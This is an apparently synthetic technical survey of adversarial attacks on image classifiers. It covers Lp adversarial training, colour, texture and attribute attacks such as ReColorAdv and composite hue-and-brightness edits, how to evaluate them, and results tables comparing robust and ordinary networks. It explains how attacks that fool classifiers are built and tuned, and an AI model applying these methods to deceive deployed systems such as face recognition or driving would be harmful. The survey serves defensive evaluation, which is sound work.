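# Protecting image classifiers against colour, texture and attribute attacks: what Lp adversarial training gives and which other defenses help

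## What Lp-robust models are trained for, and what colour, texture and attribute attacks change

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "truck" or "stop sign". Classifiers help steer cars, check faces and read medical scans, so a wrong label can do real harm. A good classifier makes few mistakes on ordinary photographs but many more on photographs that someone has edited to cause errors. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, though a person would still give it the same label as the original.

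Research on defenses has concentrated on very small changes to individual pixels. These changes are easy to define and limit, and years of work have made classifiers much harder to fool with them. But an attacker can also tint a photograph, change an object's texture or alter the lighting, and the picture will still clearly show the same thing. Whether a defense against small pixel changes helps against these attacks depends on what its designers trained it to resist.

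### Measuring a small change

The classifier receives a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. If $x$ is the full list of these numbers and $\delta$ is the list of changes the attacker adds to them, an Lp norm measures the size of $\delta$ as a single number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one number in $x$. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the Euclidean distance between the original and changed pictures.

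*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) adopted the field's customary limits. For L-infinity these are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32 pictures with 10 and 100 classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For L2 on the CIFAR sets the limit is 0.5. Researchers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number in the picture by up to 8 steps out of 255. An L2 limit of 0.5 applies to the picture as a whole, so the attacker can change one number by 127 steps or all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR picture by about 2.3 steps each. Both kinds of limit are meant to be tight enough that the correct label never changes.

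Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack. Strictly, a picture should count as robust only if no change within the bound can cause an error, but checking every change takes too much computation for networks of useful size. Evaluators instead run strong attacks and count the pictures that are still labelled correctly, so a published robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack may lower. They usually use AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones.

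### Adversarial training

The main defense is to train on attacked pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work builds on:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label of picture $x$, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution the pictures come from, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change the attacker may make. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

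Training alternates between altering the picture and updating the weights. The program starts from a random point inside the bound and runs a few rounds of projected gradient descent (PGD). In each round it computes how the loss depends on each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has left the bound. It then updates the weights on the altered picture. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 within a bound of 8. Their network scored 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% against a 20-step version of the attack, while the same architecture scored 95.2% on clean pictures after ordinary training.

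Poor tuning doesn't fully explain the lost clean accuracy, because accuracy and robustness can conflict. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) illustrated this in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* with a toy problem in which the correct label alternates along a line, at intervals as short as the distance the attacker can move a point. A classifier that labels every clean point correctly can be fooled on all of them, because the attacker can push each one across a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, whether or not it is attacked.

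Their training method, TRADES, splits the loss into a term for errors on the clean picture and a term for the difference between the network's outputs on the clean picture and on the worst permitted variant. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight on the second term from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised robust accuracy under PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%.

An Lp-robust model is a classifier trained in this way with an Lp bound as its set $\mathcal{S}$. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

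### Edits that keep the meaning

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, dropped the requirement that the change be small. They look for a picture $x^*$ that satisfies two conditions, where $F$ is the classifier and $\Omega$ is human vision:

$$\Omega(x^*)=\Omega(x)\quad\text{and}\quad F(x^*)\neq F(x)$$

This definition doesn't use a norm. But nobody can compute $\Omega$, so every practical attack is limited to some family of edits that usually don't stop people from recognising what the image shows. Three of these families matter for a defender.

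A recolouring attack changes only an image's colours. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) shows a street photograph in which the grey road has been turned blue. The classifier labels it "tench", a freshwater fish, although a car is in full view. According to the paper, blue water is common in the training pictures of tench.

A texture attack changes the surface pattern but keeps the shape. *Natural Color Fool*, a 2022 paper on recolouring, describes an earlier attack that gives a traffic sign a rusty look. A driver would still be able to read the sign.

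An attribute attack changes a property that people can name, such as age, pose or lighting. Suppose a face-recognition system can identify a certain man at forty. An attacker could use a generative model, a network that produces realistic pictures, to edit his portrait so that he looks sixty but his friends would still recognise him.

### Colour spaces

Red, green and blue (RGB) values are convenient for screens but make colour hard to reason about. The distance between two colours in RGB does not always match how different they look, and brightness is mixed into all three values. Attacks and defenses therefore often convert the picture to another colour space first.

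HSV stands for hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, and can be given in degrees. Saturation is colourfulness, with zero meaning grey. Value is the largest of the three RGB numbers. Hosseini and Poovendran shift hue and saturation by the same amount in every pixel and leave value unchanged, reasoning that people identify objects mainly by shape and that value contains the shape information.

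CIELUV is a colour space designed so that the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. It has one component for brightness, L, and two for colour, U and V. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) uses both RGB and CIELUV for ReColorAdv, an attack that recolours an image by applying the same smooth, bounded colour-to-colour function to every pixel. In the paper's example, the RGB version left bright green blotches, while the CIELUV version looked realistic. Other attacks use CIELAB, a close relative of CIELUV, or YUV, which also separates brightness from colour. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) lists examples of each.

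The word luma will come up often. It means brightness as a weighted sum of the three channels, and the weights that common image software uses to make a greyscale copy are

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

Green has the largest weight in luma because human eyes are most sensitive to it. Laidlaw and Feizi also use "luma" for the L of CIELUV, which has a different formula but serves the same purpose. Luma differs from the value in HSV, and the difference has practical consequences that can be seen in a single pixel.

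### One pixel, rotated by 60 degrees

A soft red pixel with RGB values (200, 60, 60) has a hue of 0 degrees, a saturation of 0.7 and a value of 200. Rotating the hue by 60 degrees while keeping saturation and value fixed turns it mustard yellow, (200, 200, 60). The green channel rises by 140, and red and blue don't change.

An L-infinity bound of 8/255 lets each colour channel change by at most 8 steps. This pixel's green channel changes by 140, which is 17.5 times the limit, and because the L-infinity norm measures only the largest change, one such pixel puts the whole picture out of bounds. Between red and yellow, the green channel rises by about 2.3 steps per degree of hue, so an attacker who stayed within the bound could turn the hue by less than 3.5 degrees. The change is also too large for an L2 bound of 0.5, since 140 steps is 0.55 on the 0-to-1 scale and the bound covers the whole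 picture. A CIFAR picture made entirely of such pixels would have an L2 change of about 17.6, some 35 times the limit.

Hue rotation affects strongly coloured pictures most. It keeps each channel between the pixel's smallest and largest channel values, so each channel of a nearly grey pixel such as (120, 116, 118) can change by at most 4, and the pixel stays within the bound at any angle.

Brightness also changes. The HSV value stays at 200, but luma rises from about 102 to 184, so greyscale copies of the original and edited pictures would differ visibly.

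### Why the guarantee does not reach this picture

Mądry and colleagues wanted to make the adversarial loss small, so that no permitted change would fool the network. They only partly achieved this, since PGD finds only an approximate maximum and their CIFAR-10 network still failed on more than half of the attacked pictures. Even perfect training would give no guarantee against the change that turns the red pixel yellow, because the maximum in the formula is taken over $\mathcal{S}$ and that change is not in $\mathcal{S}$. The loss on the yellow picture is not part of what training minimizes, so it could be small or large without affecting the guarantee.

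The same reasoning applies to texture and attribute attacks. If the man in the portrait turns his head slightly, dark hair replaces pale wall along one edge, and pixel values there may change by 150 or more. Rust on a white sign can change pixel values by a similar amount.

Enlarging the bound to include the hue rotation would require an L-infinity limit of 140/255, or 0.55, which is large enough to let an attacker erase the picture entirely. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, which neither a classifier nor a person could label.

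An Lp bound and a colour function allow different sets of edits, and neither set contains the other. An Lp bound lets each pixel change independently, so it has to be small or the result is noise. Laidlaw and Feizi observe that when one function recolours the whole picture, pixels that matched before still match afterwards, and outlines and shading survive even a large change. But faint random noise of 8 steps fits easily within the L-infinity bound, and no single colour function could produce it because it gives identical pixels different colours.

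Lp training may still help against recoloured pictures as a side effect, but how much it helps has to be measured. Croce and colleagues call Lp robustness "necessary but not sufficient", but they also cite several papers that found Lp training helpful against perturbations outside the set used in training.

### How far Lp robustness has come

Robustness to Lp attacks has improved steadily. These figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are from April 2026 and come from RobustBench, the public leaderboard that grew out of the work of Croce and colleagues. The L2 and ImageNet rows come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), which compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones.

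| Dataset and bound | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Top entry | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
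| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | Top entry | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Top entry | 95.51% | 87.28% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Top entry | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

The leading CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024, and Bunzel found no entries from after that year anywhere on the leaderboard. The model is a very large network, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. Its clean accuracy is only about a percentage point below the leaderboard's ordinary model, which is much smaller, so robustness now sacrifices less accuracy but requires more computing and data.

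Bunzel's figures come from AutoAttack alone and may overstate some models' robustness. MeanSparse, an add-on that its developers fitted to the leading CIFAR-10 network, seemed to raise robust accuracy to 75.28%. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defense, lowered that to 73.10%, slightly below the network's accuracy without the add-on. The L2 and ImageNet leaders in the table also use MeanSparse. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher ImageNet result that is not in Bunzel's comparison, 71.0% under AutoAttack, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion pictures.

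A typical robust model loses more clean accuracy than the top CIFAR-10 entry does. Bunzel puts the average loss under the L-infinity bounds at 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Many of the CIFAR-100 pairings are approximate, and the average loss for the exact matches alone is 14.0 points.

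## Choosing the attacks, their strength and the score

A tester measuring Lp robustness can take the attack, the bound and the score from RobustBench. No test for colour, texture and attribute changes is as widely accepted. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-UA fix a set of attacks, but anyone protecting a particular system still has to decide which edits an attacker might make, how large those edits may be and how to count failures. Each choice can change the reported accuracy by tens of percentage points.

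### Picking the attack

The best-known colour attacks are several years old. *TaFD* (2026), a paper on defending against mixed attacks, lists four in its survey of the field, all from 2018 or 2019: hue and saturation shifts, cAdv, ColorFool and ReColorAdv. They differ in how freely they change colours and in how they search for a change that works. White-box attacks use the classifier's weights to compute gradients, which show how to adjust the colour change to raise the loss, while black-box attacks use only the classifier's outputs.

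ReColorAdv is a white-box attack that stores a replacement colour for each point on a three-dimensional grid of colours. In CIELUV, Laidlaw and Feizi use 16 levels of brightness and 32 levels each of U and V, which makes 16,384 grid colours.

Few pixels match a grid colour exactly, so the attack uses trilinear interpolation to calculate the shift for the rest. Each pixel's colour lies inside a small cube with a grid colour at each of its eight corners. The pixel's shift is an average of the shifts at those corners, with more weight on nearer corners. Along a single axis, if one grid colour shifts by 20 steps and the next by 12, a pixel a quarter of the way from the first to the second shifts by 18.

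Each channel of a grid colour can move by at most 0.06 of its range in CIELUV or 0.1 in RGB. Interpolation averages these shifts, so no pixel can move further than this either. The RGB limit is about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual L-infinity limit, but still too small for the change from soft red to mustard yellow described earlier. Raising the soft red pixel's green channel by 25 steps turns its hue by only about 11 degrees.

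A smoothness penalty discourages neighbouring grid colours from moving in different directions. The attack looks for the colour function $f$ that minimizes

$$L_{\text{adv}}(f,x)+\lambda\sum_{g}\sum_{h\in N(g)}\big\|(f(g)-g)-(f(h)-h)\big\|_2$$

where $g$ runs over the grid colours, $N(g)$ is the set of neighbours of $g$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, 0.05 in the original work. The term $L_{\text{adv}}$ is positive while the correct class has the highest score and falls to zero once another class overtakes it. The attack takes 300 gradient steps with Adam, a common optimizer, and cuts back any shift that exceeds the limit. It then returns the version with the lowest loss.

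The penalty matters most on small pictures. A CIFAR picture has 1,024 pixels, far fewer than the number of grid colours, so without a penalty the function could change many pixels almost independently. The coarse brightness axis also helps, since Laidlaw and Feizi found that with a finer one the attack might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

The composite attack has far fewer parameters but allows larger changes. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, combine five edits, each controlled by a single number $\delta$:

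| Edit | What $\delta$ does | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Turns every pixel's hue by the same angle | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | Multiplies every pixel's saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | Adds to every RGB value, on a 0-to-1 scale | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | Multiplies every RGB value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | Turns the whole picture | −10° to 10° |

The attack tunes each $\delta$ by PGD, with ten steps per edit in the published tests:

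$$\delta^{t+1}=\text{clip}\big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}L)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping keeps $\delta$ within its range. The attack tunes one edit, applies it, then tunes the next on the edited image.

The order of the edits affects the outcome. For a pixel value of 0.9, adding 0.2 gives 1.1, which the attack cuts to the maximum of 1, and multiplying by 0.7 then gives 0.70. Multiplying first gives 0.83.

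To learn a good order, the attack keeps a square table of weights, with a row for each position and a column for each edit. It builds a surrogate picture by applying every edit at every position and blending the results according to the weights. The gradient of the loss on this picture shows which weights to raise. After each update, the attack rescales the table until every row and column sums to one (Sinkhorn normalization). The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for one-to-one assignment, then turns the weights into a definite order. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network kept 59.7% accuracy with the five edits in random order and 44.2% with the learned order.

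Other attacks are simpler or cover other kinds of change:

- Random hue and saturation shifts are the oldest and cheapest. Hosseini and Poovendran try up to 1,000 random shifts per picture and widen the range for saturation as they go. A single random hue shift was enough to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on more than 14% of pictures.
- ColorFool, which Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, introduced, first divides the picture into regions. It leaves people alone, keeps sky, water and vegetation within natural colour ranges, and tries random colours everywhere else without changing lightness.
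- Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE) works like the colour curves in photo-editing software. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against Image Color Transformation within Parametric Filter Space*, give each RGB channel a rising curve made of straight pieces, usually 64, and adjust the slopes by gradient steps within a fixed bound.
- cAdv reduces the picture to its lightness and has a pretrained colorization network colour it again. The attacker optimizes the colour hints that the network receives and their positions.
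- tAdv, from the same work by Bhattad and colleagues, transfers texture. It changes the pixels so that their texture statistics, measured inside a pretrained network, approach those of a picture from the class the attacker wants.
- Latent attribute edits work through a generative model. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019) adjusts the model's attribute settings until a face classifier fails, and *SemanticAdv* (2019) blends the model's internal features for the original and edited face.

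The names can be confusing. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues use "SemanticAdv" for the random hue and saturation attack and "BigAdv" for cAdv.

For a colour test, ReColorAdv and the composite attack work well together because ReColorAdv makes detailed changes within narrow limits, while the composite attack makes crude changes within wide limits. Neither tests robustness to texture or attribute changes, so testing a face-recognition system, for example, also requires an attribute attack.

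### Setting the strength

An attack needs a limit on its strength, and the units of that limit differ between attacks. An L-infinity bound of 4/255 therefore can't be compared directly with a ReColorAdv bound of 0.06, but a tester can compare how often people notice the changes each one allows.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether online workers could tell attacked images from the originals. Workers saw two pictures for a second each, with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and said whether the two were the same or different. Each attacked pair contained a photograph from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and an attacked copy of it. The study covered seven attacks at three bounds each and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Workers also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so a rate of 6% or 7% for attacked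 pairs is barely above the false-alarm rate.

The table shows the share of attacked pairs that workers called different in the 2020 study. The JPEG attack changes the picture in its compressed form, and StAdv slightly shifts the positions of pixels. PPGD and LPA may make any change within a limit on LPIPS, a distance between two pictures computed from a neural network's internal activations.

| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
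|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv (0.03, 0.06 and 0.12) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Bounds with the same label are similarly perceptible for most attacks, at least roughly, as Laidlaw and colleagues describe them, but ReColorAdv is an exception. At the medium bound, workers noticed it in 42% of pairs, while no other attack exceeded 27%. A tester who wants equal visibility should compare ReColorAdv at 0.03 with the other attacks at their medium bounds. Later papers often use 0.06, so their ReColorAdv scores come from a more visible attack than the Lp scores beside them.

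The study also checked whether LPIPS could replace human judges. LPIPS distance, computed from the activations of AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Each point in this correlation is an average for one attack at one bound, so LPIPS is a good guide to how visible an attack is overall, but it may be a much poorer guide to whether people will notice the change in a particular picture.

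Many semantic attacks should be judged by whether the altered image looks suspicious, not by whether people notice a difference from the original. As Zhao and colleagues point out, nobody has the original to compare with in realistic settings. Bhattad and colleagues came closer to testing this by showing workers an original and an attacked copy for three seconds and asking which was realistic. If people couldn't tell, they would pick the attacked copy half the time. They picked it 43% to 48% of the time for cAdv and 41% to 43% for tAdv, depending on the settings.

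An attacked image may not need to look natural. If a coloured lamp makes a stop sign look odd but a driver can still read it, a car that misses the sign has failed. In such cases, the right limit on attack strength is the point at which people stop giving the correct label. A tester can find it by showing people only the attacked pictures and asking what they contain. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework for evaluating such attacks with people. For its experiment on random hue and saturation shifts, the researchers ran a pilot with 12 people and then invited 128 workers.

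### Counting the failures

Suppose a classifier labels ten pictures correctly, and a tester then runs two attacks on each. Attack A fools the classifier on pictures 1 to 4, and attack B fools it on pictures 5 to 8. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, so the mean is also 60%. But an attacker who can choose between A and B succeeds on eight of the ten pictures. Union accuracy, the share of pictures the classifier labels correctly under every attack, is therefore 20%. If both attacks had fooled the classifier on the same four pictures, mean and union accuracy would both be 60%.

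Union accuracy is the better measure of security, since a real attacker can choose the method that works. It can never exceed the accuracy under the strongest single attack, and adding attacks can lower it but never raise it, so two union scores are comparable only if they cover the same attacks at the same bounds. The gap between mean and union accuracy can be large. In the 2020 CIFAR-10 results of Laidlaw and colleagues, a network trained against L-infinity changes kept 49.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks, 19.2% under L2, 4.8% under StAdv and 54.5% under ReColorAdv. The mean was 31.9%, and the union accuracy was 1.0%.

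Laidlaw and colleagues also report unseen mean accuracy, which is a model's average accuracy over the attacks it wasn't trained against. This measures how well robustness carries over to new attacks, but the set of attacks differs between models. The same L-infinity network has an unseen mean of 19.6%, which matches the average of its scores for L2, StAdv, ReColorAdv and LPA. Its LPA score is zero, and without LPA the average would be 26.2%. For models that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against a form of LPA, the average excludes LPA, which makes their lead on this measure look larger. A fair comparison needs one set of attacks that none of the models was trained against.

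Even union accuracy measures robustness only to attacks used one at a time. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that darkening a whole picture and then slightly changing individual pixels can produce pictures that neither edit could produce alone. A composite attack tests the classifier against such combinations, so it belongs in the set alongside the single attacks.

Some papers report attack success rate, the share of initially correct pictures on which the attack succeeds, instead of robust accuracy. This measure can favour a model that makes more mistakes without an attack. Under the hue attack on ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues' ordinary network and a network they trained against the composite attack had almost the same robust accuracy, 50.9% and 51.0%. The attack success rates were 34.3% and 17.7%, because the ordinary network had 76.1% clean accuracy and the trained network had 60.0%. A reader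 given only the success rates would wrongly conclude that the trained network makes far fewer errors under attack.

### How a test can mislead

Testing only with random edits is a common mistake, because it can overstate robustness. Zhao and colleagues compared gradient steps with random sampling of the same colour curves, and random sampling remained weaker even with ten times as many steps. ColorFool also searches at random, and raising its tries from 1,000 to 1,500 increased its success rate against their ImageNet classifier only from 64.6% to 65.4%, while ACE reached 88.7% in 100 steps. Part of the gap between the two attacks may come from ColorFool's limits, which keep colours natural.

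An optimized attack can also stop too early. When Laidlaw and Feizi ran ReColorAdv on an L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 55.4% after 100 steps and 50.6% after 300. A tester should keep raising the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.

A defense can look strong or useless depending on the bound at which it is tested. In the perceptibility study, ReColorAdv's success rate against a classifier trained to resist it was 14.8% at the small bound, 30.8% at the medium and 71.1% at the large. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with ACE. A network trained at one setting resisted milder attacks but did worse against more aggressive ones. It is safer to report accuracy at several bounds, including at least one larger than the one used in training. If accuracy hardly falls as the bound grows, the attack may be faulty.

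Some edits change the correct label. A green banana turned yellow is still a banana, but a classifier that sorts ripe fruit from unripe should change its label. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) studies a robot that must pick up an object of a given colour while an attacker shines a spotlight on the scene. The paper's defense, ChromaGuard, varies brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness widely but keeps hue fixed. With this defense, the robot succeeded in 88.8% of attacked runs and never grasped an object of the wrong colour in runs without an attack. A tester for such a task should likewise keep hue fixed or shift it only within the range where the colour keeps its name.

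Attribute edits carry the same risk, since making a face look older changes the correct output of an age classifier. Hosseini and Poovendran also warn that pictures from generative models may look natural but belong to a different class from the original. To avoid counting a classifier's correct answers as errors, testers can have people label a sample of the attacked pictures and exclude edits that change the labels people give.

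Attacks called semantic may also contain ordinary pixel noise. tAdv optimizes the pixels directly with no limit on how much they change, and Bhattad and colleagues describe the resulting changes as high-frequency, meaning they vary sharply between nearby pixels. The attack could therefore succeed because of the new texture, fine noise or both. *Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (2023) explicitly includes noise in its attack, which edits an attribute and then adds a perturbation within an Lp bound.

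The noise in a mixed attack can account for much of the damage. In Hsiung and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ImageNet network kept 20.6% accuracy under the composite attack's five edits and 0% once L-infinity noise was added. A tester who uses a mixed attack should report the score with and without the noise, because otherwise a defense that only removes noise may appear to resist the edits too.

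The last problem concerns defenses that process the picture before classifying it, for instance by removing its colour. Zhao and colleagues made ACE pictures against a colour classifier and then converted them to greyscale, which cut the attack's success rate from 88.7% to 30.9%. But their attack didn't account for the conversion. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a CIFAR-10 network on greyscale pictures and ran ReColorAdv through the conversion step. The network kept 4.1% accuracy, hardly more than the 3.0% of an ordinary colour network. The attacks and networks differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the second is the relevant test for an attacker who knows about the conversion.

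Every defense needs an adaptive attack like this one. Zhao and colleagues note that many defenses reported as strongly robust later failed against simple adaptive attacks. The tester builds an adaptive attack by including every preprocessing step in the gradient computation. If a step has no usable gradient, the tester can substitute a smoother approximation during the search and then score the result on the real system. Laidlaw and Feizi had to do something similar for HSV, because the derivative of the conversion from RGB jumps abruptly. If the defense makes random choices, the attack should average its gradients over many of them. A black-box attack is a useful check. If it beats the gradient attack under the same limits, the gradients are misleading and the robust accuracy is too high.

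## Testing an Lp-robust model against recolouring

Published tests of Lp-robust models against recolouring seem to contradict each other, mostly because the attacks differ in how far they move colours and how finely they can adjust them. Lp training raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 from almost nothing to about half or more when the attacker may shift each colour only a little. However, Lp-robust models do worse than ordinary ones against attacks that can turn the hue all the way round the colour wheel or strongly change brightness and contrast.

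### Small, bounded recolouring

The evidence in favour of Lp training comes from ReColorAdv, an attack that recolours the whole image with one smooth function. Laidlaw and Feizi tested it in 2019 on CIFAR-10, mainly against the small ResNet-32. Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 with the larger ResNet-50 and added ImageNet-100. Both tests used the CIELUV version with a limit of 0.06. The last column below is the fall in accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

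| Test | Training | Clean accuracy | Under ReColorAdv | Proportion lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | L-infinity | 84.8% | 50.6% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 | TRADES | 84.4% | 59.2% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 2020 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.4% | almost 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 2020 | L-infinity | 86.8% | 54.5% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, 2020 | L2 | 85.0% | 53.5% | 37% |
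| CIFAR-10, 2020 | TRADES | 84.9% | 60.6% | 29% |
| ImageNet-100, 2020 | Ordinary | 89.1% | 2.4% | 97% |
| ImageNet-100, 2020 | L-infinity | 81.7% | 37.5% | 54% |
| ImageNet-100, 2020 | L2 | 75.3% | 31.2% | 59% |

TRADES does best in both CIFAR-10 tests. In the 2019 test, the TRADES model used a larger network, a WideResNet, which may explain part of its lead. The 2020 test used the same architecture for every model, and TRADES was still 6 points ahead of standard L-infinity training.

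Not all adversarial training gives this benefit. Networks that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against StAdv, which shifts pixels to new positions, kept only 5.1% accuracy under ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on ImageNet-100. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that robustness carries over between pixel noise and recolouring because both change pixel values in place, while StAdv moves features within the image.

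On CIFAR-10, Lp training comes close to the 65.0% that training on ReColorAdv itself gave in 2020. On ImageNet-100, it falls far short of the 69.3% that the network trained on ReColorAdv scored.

The 2020 scores may be somewhat too high because those tests used only 200 attack steps. In the 2019 test, increasing the steps from 100 to 300 lowered the TRADES network's accuracy from 64.8% to 59.2%.

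### Wide changes

Hsiung and colleagues tested much larger edits. Their 2023 ImageNet results compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255. The tests begin with hue alone and add one type of edit at a time. For each combination, the attack learns the order in which to apply the edits. "Correct pictures lost" is the attack success rate.

| Edits | Ordinary: accuracy | L-infinity: accuracy | Ordinary: correct pictures lost | L-infinity: correct pictures lost |
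|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 34.3% | 39.9% |
| + saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 40.0% | 45.8% |
| + rotation | 33.4% | 21.9% | 56.2% | 65.0% |
| + brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 66.2% | 76.9% |
| + contrast | 21.1% | 9.0% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
| + L-infinity noise | 0.0% | 2.8% | 100% | 95.5% |

The L-infinity network is behind until the attack adds the kind of noise it was trained to resist, and then it leads by less than 3 points. Rotation isn't a colour change, but it doesn't cause the earlier gap, since the network trails by 11.9 points before rotation is added and 11.5 after.

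The other datasets show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, all five edits together leave an ordinary ResNet-50 with 44.2% accuracy and one adversarially trained with L-infinity perturbations with 21.3%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Hsiung and colleagues found 68.7% accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet and 34.7% for one trained with TRADES.

A different wide attack gives some independent support. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues randomly shifted the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 pictures to attack a ResNet-110. The attack fooled the ordinary network on 86.7% of pictures. The rate rose to 89.6% after retraining with a loss that keeps the internal features of different classes apart, and to 96.6% when adversarial training was added to that loss. Over the same three networks, the success of an L-infinity attack fell from 96.9% to 50.0%. Adversarial training was tested only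 in combination with the loss, so the test can't fully isolate its effect.

### The hue result, counted two ways

On ImageNet, the hue attack lowers the L-infinity network's accuracy by 24.3 points, slightly less than the 25.2 points the ordinary network loses. The L-infinity network is still 12.8 points less accurate under attack because its clean accuracy was already 13.7 points lower, at 62.4% compared with 76.1%.

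A fairer comparison looks only at pictures that each network labelled correctly to begin with. The hue attack turns 34.3% of these into errors for the ordinary network and 39.9% for the L-infinity network. By this count Lp training does make the network more sensitive to hue, but only modestly. (The shares are slightly larger than the falls in accuracy imply, because a hue change sometimes corrects a mistake.)

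We estimate that lower clean accuracy accounts for about 70% of the 12.8-point gap, and greater sensitivity to hue for the rest. Under attack, the ordinary network keeps 66.9% of its clean accuracy. If the L-infinity network kept the same proportion, it would score 41.7%, which is 9.2 points below the ordinary network. It actually scores 38.1%, another 3.6 points lower.

For the five edits together, the balance is reversed:

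| Test | Total gap | From lower clean accuracy | From greater sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, hue | 12.8 points | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet, five edits | 12.1 points | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, five edits | 22.9 points | 3.8 | 19.1 |

A network with better clean accuracy would therefore close most of the hue gap but much less of the composite gap. This calculation may still overstate the benefit of Lp training. The L-infinity network labels fewer pictures correctly, and those are probably the easier ones, which should survive an attack more often. Comparing the two networks only on pictures that both label correctly would remove this bias.

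### The effect of each edit on its own

Hsiung and colleagues also tested each edit alone, which shows which ones account for the extra sensitivity. The table gives the share of initially correctly classified images that ResNet-50 networks misclassified after each edit.

| Edit | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 14.4% | 19.3% | 34.3% | 39.9% |
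| Saturation | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Brightness | 3.3% | 11.7% | 9.5% | 14.6% |
| Contrast | 1.6% | 8.4% | 5.9% | 10.8% |
| Rotation | 8.0% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 19.9% |

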